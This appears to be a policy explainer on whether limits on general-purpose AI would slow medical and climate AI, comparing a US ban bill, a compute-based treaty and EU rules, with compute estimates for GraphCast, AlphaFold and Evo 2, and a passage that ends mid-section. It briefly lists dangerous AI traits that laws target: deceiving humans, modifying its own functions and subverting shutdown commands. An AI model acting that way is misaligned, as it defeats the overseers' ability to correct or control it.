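# Would restricting general-purpose AI slow specialised AI in medicine and climate?

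## How can a specialised AI system depend on general-purpose AI?

A specialised AI system does one job, such as reading mammograms or forecasting the weather. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind Claude, GPT and Gemini, can do many unrelated jobs. Some politicians, researchers and campaigners want to limit or halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating. The bill defines superintelligence broadly, as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many tasks.

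Opponents answer that such limits would hold back cures and climate progress. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank in Washington, called the bill "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wants developers to slow down but not to stop. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Supporters of limits add that specialised tools can continue without increasingly general models. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* makes this case for "Tool AI", meaning AI that stays under human control, but acknowledges that curing every disease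 would then take longer. Who is right depends on what each specialised system consists of and who pays for it.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | An AI model that learned from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks | The model behind Claude can summarise a patient's notes and also write a computer program |
| Specialised system | An AI system for one field or task, whatever model lies underneath | A program that looks for tumours in mammograms |
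| Frontier model | A general-purpose model among the most capable in existence at the time | The newest GPT model, when a doctor asks it about a puzzling case |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | The file that a weather centre copies onto its own computers to run a forecasting model |
| Training | The process that sets the weights | A computer compares a model's forecasts with decades of past weather and adjusts the weights to shrink the errors |
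| Running a model (inference) | Using the finished weights to produce an answer | The weather model takes this morning's observations and computes tomorrow's temperatures |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data from one field | Engineers train a general-purpose model further on radiological images |
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic steps that training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP) | Training a very large weather model might take 10^24 FLOP, a million billion billion steps |

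The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose AI with "narrow" AI, which performs one specific task or a few very similar ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as the part of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art.

The line between general and narrow AI is less firm than these definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this type to other jobs, such as finding where a small molecule binds to a protein. By contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than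 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only forecast weather falls outside this definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. AlphaFold 3 would normally fall outside it too, because it produces molecular structures. A law against more capable "general-purpose AI" could therefore restrict some drug research, depending on the definition legislators choose.

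An AI system includes a model and everything around it, such as the user interface, the filters and the links to other software. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system that uses it. A hospital product can be specialised in its use even though it runs on a general-purpose model.

### Four routes of dependence

A specialised AI system can depend on general-purpose AI for models, methods, hardware, or money and people. Many systems depend on it in more than one of these ways, and a restriction can cut off one without affecting the others.

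A specialised system depends on general-purpose AI most directly when it is built on a general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Pre-training, which gives the model its broad knowledge, needs the most computing, with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. A medical software company can skip that stage. It can fine-tune a finished model on its own data, add filters and an interface for doctors, and sell the result. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes an industry settling into two layers, with some companies building general models and others adapting them, and attributes this to specialising a general model being much easier than broadening a specialised one. The paper also cites evidence that, in many cases, extra training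 for a task improves performance more than upgrading the underlying model. If that holds in medicine, a company could keep improving its product for some time after the underlying model had stopped advancing.

A specialised system's dependence on a general-purpose model can be hard to see from outside. In a method called distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have made highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 of the teacher's examples. A small diagnostic model on a hospital's own computer may get much of its skill from a large general model that the hospital never uses. Because the student needs an existing teacher, distillation spreads abilities cheaply but does not directly extend the most advanced ones.

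A specialised system that contains no general-purpose model can still use the same methods. Most leading general-purpose models use the transformer, a design that lets a model give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. The transformer has also improved translation, speech recognition and image recognition, and meteorologists can train one on weather records without any text. Published methods stay available whatever happens to the companies that use them, so the risk from a halt here is to the supply of new ideas. Developers of specialised systems may also rely on general-purpose AI to write software. The people who build a program to read medical scans may use a language model every day, even if their product doesn't contain one. In some studies, programmers with AI coding assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster, and those studies predate the much stronger tools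 of 2026.

Nearly all modern AI uses the same kinds of hardware. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation, were first made for computer graphics, so AI grew on equipment that another industry had paid for. Today a weather model and a chatbot can train in the same data centre. Large buyers can leave small ones short of chips, but their orders also fund factories and better designs. Keep The Future Human predicts that demand for chips would stay very large even if the size of training runs were capped, since smaller models need them too.

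Specialised AI may depend on general-purpose AI for money and people, and the two camps disagree most about this form of dependence. The pseudonymous essayist wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. *Keep The Future Human* predicts that companies would move their resources into smaller, better and more specialised systems. This more hopeful view has some historical support. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, describes the early commercial uses of AI as narrow but extremely profitable, so specialised systems have funded themselves before. Those used by hospitals or weather services may not be as profitable.

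### The economics of a shared technology

ITIF calls AI "the most important general-purpose technology of the coming decades". The economics paper *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) uses "general-purpose technology" for the few technologies that drive growth across a whole economy, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer chip. Many industries use these technologies, they keep improving, and each improvement makes research in those industries more productive.

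The electric motor shows why the last of these matters. Motors supplied less than 5% of installed horsepower in the United States around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. They saved energy, and they also let factory owners rearrange the whole plant, because machines no longer had to be connected by belts and shafts to a central steam engine. Medicine gained from chips in a similar way. A CT scanner has to process millions of pieces of data within seconds, which cheap circuits made possible.

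In the model, z is the quality of the shared technology and T is the level of technology that a field reaches through its own research. The central assumption is that a higher z raises the value of each further unit of T. A simple version makes this concrete. Suppose that each unit of T earns the field b + s × z, where b is the part that owes nothing to the shared technology and s measures how heavily the field depends on it. Suppose also that research gets harder as it goes on, so that the next unit costs c × T. The field continues until the cost of one more unit equals its value, which gives:

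T = (b + s × z) / c

Two imaginary fields both start with z = 10 and c = 1. The first depends heavily on the shared technology, with b = 2 and s = 0.8, so T = 2 + 8 = 10. The second barely depends on it, with b = 9 and s = 0.1, so T = 9 + 1 = 10. The two look alike from outside, but if z rises to 15, T rises to 14 in the first field, a gain of 40%, and to only 10.5 in the second, a gain of 5%. A law that held z at 10 would deprive each field of its gain.

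Specialised applications also influence the technology they depend on. When hospitals or forecasters build better applications, they buy more of the shared technology. This gives its makers more reason to improve it, which helps every other user. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg cite the common claim that the US Defense Department's orders built much of the American microelectronics industry in the 1950s and 1960s, to the benefit of civilian buyers. Similarly, orders from frontier AI companies may now be supporting the development of the chips that weather models use. But when chips are scarce, a very large customer can also leave others short. The theory leaves this out because it assumes that makers can supply any quantity at a constant cost.

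Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that ordinary markets produce "too little, too late" innovation, because neither the makers of the shared technology nor its users collect the full benefit of their own work. Opponents of restrictions can fairly cite this result to argue that limits would further slow progress that is already too slow. But the model does not include accidents, misuse or loss of control, so its ideal pace does not reflect the harms that the restrictions are meant to prevent.

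The value of s also depends on which technology z stands for. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI as a whole has all three features of a general-purpose technology, and names medicine among the fields that benefit. But AI as a whole includes chips, training methods and frontier language models, and a field can have a different s for each. A weather model might need excellent chips but gain almost nothing from a better chatbot. ITIF could therefore be right about the importance of AI in general but wrong about how a halt to frontier models would affect a particular field. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out an equation for estimating such effects but had not yet estimated it, so s has to come from evidence about each field.

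### Three meanings of "slow"

The claim that restrictions would slow work in medicine or climate can mean that people would lose systems they already use, that they would miss improvements they would otherwise have had, or that effort would move from one field to another. One law can affect each of these differently. For example, it might leave the scan-reading software in every hospital running, delay the next diagnostic assistant, and lead some engineers to move from chatbots to weather forecasting.

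| What happens | z | c | T, heavily dependent field | T, barely dependent field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, or a freeze at today's quality | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| No restriction, and the shared technology improves | 15 | 1 | 14 | 10.5 |
| The field loses the shared technology altogether | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| A freeze, after which chips and staff become cheaper | 10 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| A freeze, after which investors leave and research becomes dearer | 10 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

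Losing a system already in use would do the most damage to a field that depends heavily on general-purpose AI, but a halt to training would not directly cause that loss. A trained model keeps working for as long as someone has the weights, the chips and permission to run it. Developers cannot recall open weights once they have released them, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A product that uses a company's model over the internet is more at risk, because the company could withdraw the model or go out of business. An existing model also need not go out of date immediately, because developers can fine-tune it again or connect it to a database of recent facts, such as newly approved drugs, without repeating the expensive pre-training.

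Missed improvements are harder to measure because they have to be estimated against a future that didn't happen. The loss also depends on what the law restricts. Since early 2025, a growing share of progress has come from training after pre-training and from giving models more computing power while they run. A limit on the size of pre-training runs would still allow part of that progress, and z would be between 10 and 15. A ban on all improvements to general-purpose models would keep z at 10.

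A shift of effort could help or hurt a field. If a freeze made chips and engineers 10% cheaper, the barely dependent field would end up about 6% ahead of where it would have been with no restriction. If investors withdrew and research became 20% more expensive, it would end up about 21% behind. The heavily dependent field would fall behind in both cases, by about 21% in the first and 40% in the second.

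## What would the proposed limits forbid, and what would they leave alone?

A government that wants to limit AI can ban systems by what they can do, by how much computing went into their training, or by the purpose and design that developers give them. A protein model may be legal under one of these limits and illegal under another, even if the legislators behind both worry only about superintelligence.

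### Limits by capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) defines the AI it would forbid mostly by capability, and that definition narrowed during September 2026. The summary that Sanders and Casar published early that month covered AI that matched human abilities across many tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill the two introduced on 23 September covers only AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

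Specialised systems do not come close to meeting either test. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, can forecast the weather better than any unaided person, but it works only in that domain. The same is true of a program that reads mammograms.

The bill's list of "precursor" traits reaches much further. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund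 or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and the ban on deployment covers internal company use as well as sales to the public.

The weapons trait could apply to a biology model such as Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California. Evo 2 learned from the DNA of many species and can propose new sequences. In 2025 researchers used models from the Evo family to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked in the laboratory. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But the skills needed to design them are related to those needed to design dangerous viruses. Evo 2's developers tried to prevent that use by training the model without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. Because the weights are open, however, someone could fine-tune the model on the missing genomes.

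Whether Evo 2 would then be illegal depends on how a court reads "uplift" and "could lead to". "Uplift" normally means help beyond what a person could get without the system, and a model that suggests sequences does not supply the laboratory skill to make or spread a virus. A court could also ask whether the trait "could lead to" superintelligence in this particular system. A DNA model has no obvious path to superintelligence, so Evo 2 would be legal on that reading. If the six listed traits count automatically, it might be illegal. The sponsors' summary contains no exemption for medicine or science that would settle the matter.

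The trait on automating AI research raises a similar difficulty in medical imaging. Radiology researchers use a program called nnU-Net that chooses the design and training settings of a neural network for each new collection of scans, a job that engineers used to do by hand. Read literally, the trait covers nnU-Net, because the program automates part of AI development. A regulator would probably leave it alone, since nobody thinks a tool for outlining tumours will produce superintelligence, but its users would be relying on the regulator's judgement.

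Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw the general-purpose frontier models that people already use. Schlangen bases this on the sponsors' statement, in the press release introducing the bill, that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are precursor traits. If that is right, a hospital whose diagnostic assistant runs on one of those models would lose a working tool. In the simple model of the previous section, a heavily dependent field would then fall from 10 to 2, which is far worse than a freeze.

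According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. This gives some reason to expect a milder result, because a company might be able to keep a model on the market by training the dangerous ability out of it. Removing the ability to do AI research would be hard, however, because a model that can write and debug software for a hospital can also do so for an AI laboratory.

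The bill's temporary pause is easier to apply because it is based on training compute. According to Stan, it would cover advanced AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued its rules. After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public. A medical company that builds on a frontier model would depend on its supplier completing these steps, even if its own product needed no charter.

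Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". His description is accurate for the pause, since specialised models have so far used much less than 10^25 FLOP. It is less clearly accurate for the precursor ban, which has no minimum size.

The penalties make this uncertainty more serious. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A university unsure whether its DNA model gives "uplift" might delete it, and a charity might decline to fund another, even if no prosecutor would have brought a case. The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept.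 of AI* (2026) gives it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

A British bill shows that a limit on capability can be much narrower. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI and introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, is aimed at systems that could seriously damage national security. As quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill requires that the damage come from a capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities in charge. No plausible weather or protein model can do that. Sobel told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine, and distinguished superintelligence, which he said was not a tool. The bill would also restrict precursors to superintelligence, so its effect on research would depend on how ministers defined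 them. Bills like this one, which individual members introduce without government backing, rarely become law.

### Limits by training compute

Officials can estimate training compute before a model exists, which is an advantage when setting limits. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

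The treaty would sort new training runs into three bands. Developers could carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. That limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese general-purpose model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they expect negotiators to adjust it.

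A second rule would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to stay in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Breaking the training ban in secret with a cluster this small would therefore be very slow.

A hospital or weather service could still own a small cluster outright and use a larger one at a monitored site. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance could leak sensitive information, which would matter to a hospital that trains models on patients' records.

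The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 within three years to block the same abilities. They would rather stop the research than keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers.

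The research limits explicitly exempt safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues intend the limits to block more capable general models while people continue to create "safe and beneficial narrow AI models". But they describe the training ban by size alone. Unless negotiators extended the exemption to training, the ban would cover a harmless biology model above 10^24 as well as a chatbot of the same size.

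Another rule could affect specialised models well below the ban. In the monitored band, inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list, and would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. Biologists often need new methods. Evo 2, for example, uses a design called StripedHyena 2 instead of the standard transformer, partly because it handles very long stretches of DNA better. Under the treaty, a team that invented such a design might not be allowed to use it, even in a training run of a permitted size.

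The European Union considers both training compute and generality when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses ten times the Commission's threshold of 10^23 but does not count as general-purpose, because it can only forecast the weather. The MIRI treaty would ban a weather model trained with slightly more compute.

The two sets of rules also differ in their consequences. European law does not ban models for their size. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and it presumes that those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carry "systemic risk", which their developers must assess and reduce. The EU can set a low threshold because crossing it adds duties rather than a ban. A treaty that banned models under the same definition would spare weather models but stop the language models that many medical products run on.

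Any compute limit also has to deal with fine-tuning. Suppose that a company takes a finished language model with 70 billion weights and trains it further on one billion tokens of medical text, a token being a short piece of a word. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × weights × tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than a twentieth of the MIRI monitoring threshold if only the fine-tuning counts. If officials add the compute used to train the original model, the company may be over the limit before it starts. The Commission's guidelines instead use a ratio. A company that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and few medical companies would come near that.

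### Which specialised models cross the thresholds?

For models whose developers have published their hardware and training time, a simple formula gives a rough figure:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training achieves in practice. The table assumes 40%. GraphCast, for example, trained for about four weeks, or 2.4 million seconds, on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips:

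32 × (2.75 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.4 × 10^6) ≈ 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Aurora is Microsoft's model of the weather and atmosphere, and AlphaFold 2 is the predecessor of AlphaFold 3. The last column gives the number of H100s that would match each cluster's top speed, for comparison with the treaty's limit of 16.

| Model | Chips | Top speed per chip (operations per second) | Training time | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Cluster in H100-equivalents |
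|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 | 2.75 × 10^14 | 28 days | 8.5 × 10^21 | 9 |
| Aurora | 32 A100 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 17.5 days | 6.0 × 10^21 | 10 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 64 TPU v3 | 1.23 × 10^14 | 11 days | 3.0 × 10^21 | 8 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 256 A100 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 20 days | 5.5 × 10^22 | 81 |

These estimates are close to those of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used to train AI models. It gives about 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2 and about 4 × 10^22 for AlphaFold 3. The gap for AlphaFold 3 comes from assuming lower utilisation.

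The rule of thumb for fine-tuning works better for the largest biology models, because their developers published the number of weights and tokens. ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion weights and was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens, which gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the company's figure of 1.07 × 10^24. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, also in line with its developers' figure. A smaller Evo 2, with 7 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens, comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

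| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^22 (MIRI: monitored) | Above 10^24 (MIRI: banned) | At least 10^25 (S. 5493: paused) | General-purpose under EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | No | No | No | No |
| Aurora | 6 × 10^21 | Uncertain | No | No | No |
| GraphCast | 9 × 10^21 | Uncertain | No | No | No |
| AlphaFold 3 | 4–6 × 10^22 | Yes | No | No | Normally no |
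| Evo 2, small version | 1 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No | Normally no |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | No | Normally no |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | No | Normally no |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The estimated training compute for the two weather models is too close to 10^22 operations to tell whether they would need monitoring. If their chips had run at full speed, GraphCast would have used 2.1 × 10^22 operations and Aurora 1.5 × 10^22. Both are far below the ban threshold, and a model trained with a hundred times GraphCast's estimated compute would still be just under it. Both models were also trained on clusters small enough to stay outside monitored sites.

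Most systems that read medical scans are even smaller. Training a model to read mammograms for a week on eight A100 chips, at the same utilisation, would use about 6 × 10^20 FLOP and would need neither approval nor a monitored site.

The MIRI limit would mainly affect biology. ESM3 is only 7% above the limit, so slightly less training would have brought it into compliance. Evo 2's training would have had to be cut by more than half. Both models already exist, and the treaty is meant to preserve access to current, safe AI applications, so the limit would instead restrict their successors. Those would probably be larger, so the limit would matter more with each generation.

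The threshold that would trigger the American pause is 10^25 FLOP. Training the largest Evo 2 model took less than a quarter of that, while OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. For now, a threshold of 10^25 separates specialised science from frontier models fairly well without any definition of "general-purpose". It would stop doing so if biologists began training models with five times as much compute as the largest Evo 2.

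Governments may want to restrict biology models, however. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 both exceed the lower threshold. The order required only reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but it shows that fear of biological weapons can lead a government to treat specialised models more strictly than general ones.

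The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, could affect all of these models at once because it targets data centres regardless of what runs in them.

### Limits by purpose and design

Some proposals try to describe the dangerous kind of system directly. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and wrote the essay behind Keep The Future Human, would forbid AI that combines high autonomy (pursuing goals over time with little supervision), high generality (competence across many kinds of task) and high intelligence (performance at or above the level of human experts). Systems with only one or two of these properties would still be allowed, with safety requirements that rise with the risk.

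Most specialised systems would pass this test. AlphaFold is highly capable, but it does one job, and only when a scientist asks it to. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. Evo 2 would also pass because it has little autonomy and works only with DNA, though other laws might address its possible use in weapons.

A medical assistant that runs on a frontier model is the difficult case. It already has two of the three properties, since the underlying model is both general and intelligent. If it only answers a doctor's questions, its autonomy is low. If the hospital adds software that lets it order tests, read the results the next morning and change the treatment plan, the system may have all three, even though the model's weights are the same. A ban on systems with all three would still allow the assistant to give doctors expert advice, but not to act unsupervised. That would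 be a small loss for many hospitals, though it might be a larger one in a region with very few doctors.

Enforcement is harder for the same reason. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre or check its electricity use. To judge a system's autonomy, the inspector needs to know what software surrounds the model, who must approve its actions and how it behaves over days of work. Customers can change all of these after the sale, and if the weights are open, the developer may never find out. Companies would also have a strong incentive to describe an autonomous system as a tool.

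Aguirre therefore backs up the definition with measures that are easier to apply. One caps training at 10^27 FLOP, more than 400 times what the largest Evo 2 used. Another caps the speed of running a model at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, paying for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. They could avoid this liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, so the burden of proof would fall on the company, which knows the system best. The caps are far above what any specialised model in the table uses, but they would also allow general-purpose models far beyond the MIRI limit.

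Casar has since suggested a narrower law than S. 5493, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview in November 2026, Casar called it "a really important priority" for the next Congress and said it might win Republican votes. Such a law would prohibit one way of making AI, so hospitals could keep their assistants, biologists could train larger DNA models, and companies could keep improving general-purpose models with human researchers.

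The limits would hold medicine back by slowing improvement in those general-purpose models. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If more than half of the extra speed came from AI, a ban that removed AI's contribution would slow improvement by at least a quarter. This figure is rough because the estimate covers only one company and one type of task. Progress at three-quarters of today's pace would still be fast.

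A ban on recursive self-improvement would be hard to define and even harder to enforce. Casar referred to S. 5493 when the interviewer asked how a ban would work, but Schlangen points out that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it. AI already writes much of the code at leading laboratories, so a law would have to specify how much of the work a human must do, and inspectors would need access to a company's daily research to check compliance. Recursive self-improvement needs no special building and can use the same chips as permitted work.

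Scher and colleagues accept a broader limit because they think narrower ones would fail. Training at the frontier needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can trace through the few companies that make them. Capability tests come too late, because developers have to train a system before anyone can test it. Once a dangerous model exists, officials would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be far more invasive. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among the drawbacks of their plan.

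Negotiators could reduce that loss without giving up the ability to count chips. They could keep 10^24 as the general limit and license larger training runs for a single field, with inspectors confirming that the training data consists of weather records or DNA. The European definition shows that a legal text can separate such models from language models, and the MIRI plan already puts inspectors at the sites where they would be trained. Climate researchers would rarely need the exception, but biologists would need it soon, and inspectors would have to judge how dangerous the biological data is as well as confirm its type.

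## Do AI weather and climate models need general-purpose models?

The AI models that now forecast the weather contain no language model and are trained on decades of temperatures, winds and pressures rather than text. A public weather service can train a good one in about three days. These models use designs and chips from the wider AI industry. They also depend on physics-based forecasting, which supplies their training data and usually the starting point for each new forecast.

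### How a physics-based forecast works

Forecasters begin by working out the present state of the atmosphere. Satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft measure it but leave large gaps, especially over the oceans. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation funded mostly by European states, fills these gaps through data assimilation. Its computers take the last forecast for the current hour as a first guess. They adjust this guess until a short forecast started from it fits the latest observations as well as possible, given the likely errors in the forecast and the observations. The result, called an analysis, gives the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid.

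A supercomputer then moves the analysis forward in small time steps. At each step it solves equations for air movement, heat flow and the changes of water between vapour, liquid and ice. Individual clouds are too small for the grid, so scientists represent their average effect with approximate formulas called parameterisations. ECMWF's program, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has a grid spacing of 0.1 degrees, or about 10 km. Its high-resolution ten-day forecast, HRES, takes around an hour to produce.

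Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, an ensemble called ENS. If a storm reaches the coast in 40 of the 50, forecasters can put the risk at about 80%.

Better equations and faster computers have traditionally added about one day of useful forecast range per decade. Scientists have to study the huge archives of past weather and then improve traditional forecasting programs by hand, whereas a machine-learning model can learn from the archives directly.

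### GraphCast step by step

GraphCast keeps the analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network. As Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues explain in *GraphCast* (2022), the network starts from two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one six hours earlier, which together show how the weather is changing. Each state is a grid with a spacing of 0.25 degrees, about 28 km at the equator, and a little over a million points. Every point has 5 surface variables, such as temperature and rainfall, and 6 atmospheric variables at 37 heights:

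5 + 6 × 37 = 227 values per point

That makes about 236 million numbers for one state of the world's weather.

The first part of the network, the encoder, transfers these numbers to a coarser mesh that covers the globe evenly. To build the mesh, the developers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split every triangle into four, did this six times in total to reach 40,962 points, and kept the long connections from the earlier, coarser versions. In the second part, the processor, each mesh point updates its values 16 times, using the values of the points it is connected to. The long connections let a change over the Atlantic affect Europe within a few updates. The last part, the decoder, converts the result back to the original grid and gives the change in each variable over the next six hours.

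GraphCast adds that change to the current state to get the forecast for six hours ahead. It then takes that forecast as input and repeats the process. Forty repetitions produce a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on one of Google's TPU v4 chips.

The training data came from ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF made by running one fixed version of its assimilation system over decades of old observations. Because the method stays the same, changes in the data are more likely to reflect changes in the weather than in the software. GraphCast trained on the years 1979 to 2017. A computer compared its forecasts with ERA5 data for the same hours and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared error, at first over one step and later over 12 steps, or three days. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips. The model has 36.7 million weights, while the language model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion,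 about 18,000 times as many.

### The tests against physics

Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on weather from 2018, which it had not seen in training. GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast range. They scored each system against its own kind of analysis, so that neither began with an error at hour zero, and chose starting times that gave both the same amount of recent data. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere. When they excluded the two highest levels, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining combinations.

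One objection is that squared error favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a town, with winds of 100 km/h on one side and calm on the other. A forecaster who picks a side is wrong by 100 km/h on both sides half the time, for an average squared error of 5,000. A forecast of 50 km/h on both sides is always wrong by 50, for a squared error of 2,500, even though neither side will have that wind. To check for this, Lam and colleagues blurred each system's forecasts by the amount that gave it the best score. GraphCast still scored better on 88% of targets, so blurring explains little of its lead. Blurring does make a single GraphCast forecast less useful for judging how bad a storm might get.

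GenCast, Google DeepMind's next model, avoids most of the blurring by producing many sharp forecasts. It uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators, to refine random noise in stages into a plausible state of the weather 12 hours ahead. Different noise gives a different forecast, so repeated runs form an ensemble.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, compared 50 of these forecasts with the 50 of ENS, using a measure called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). With x for the forecasts in the ensemble and y for what happened:

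CRPS = average distance between x and y − ½ × average distance between two forecasts x

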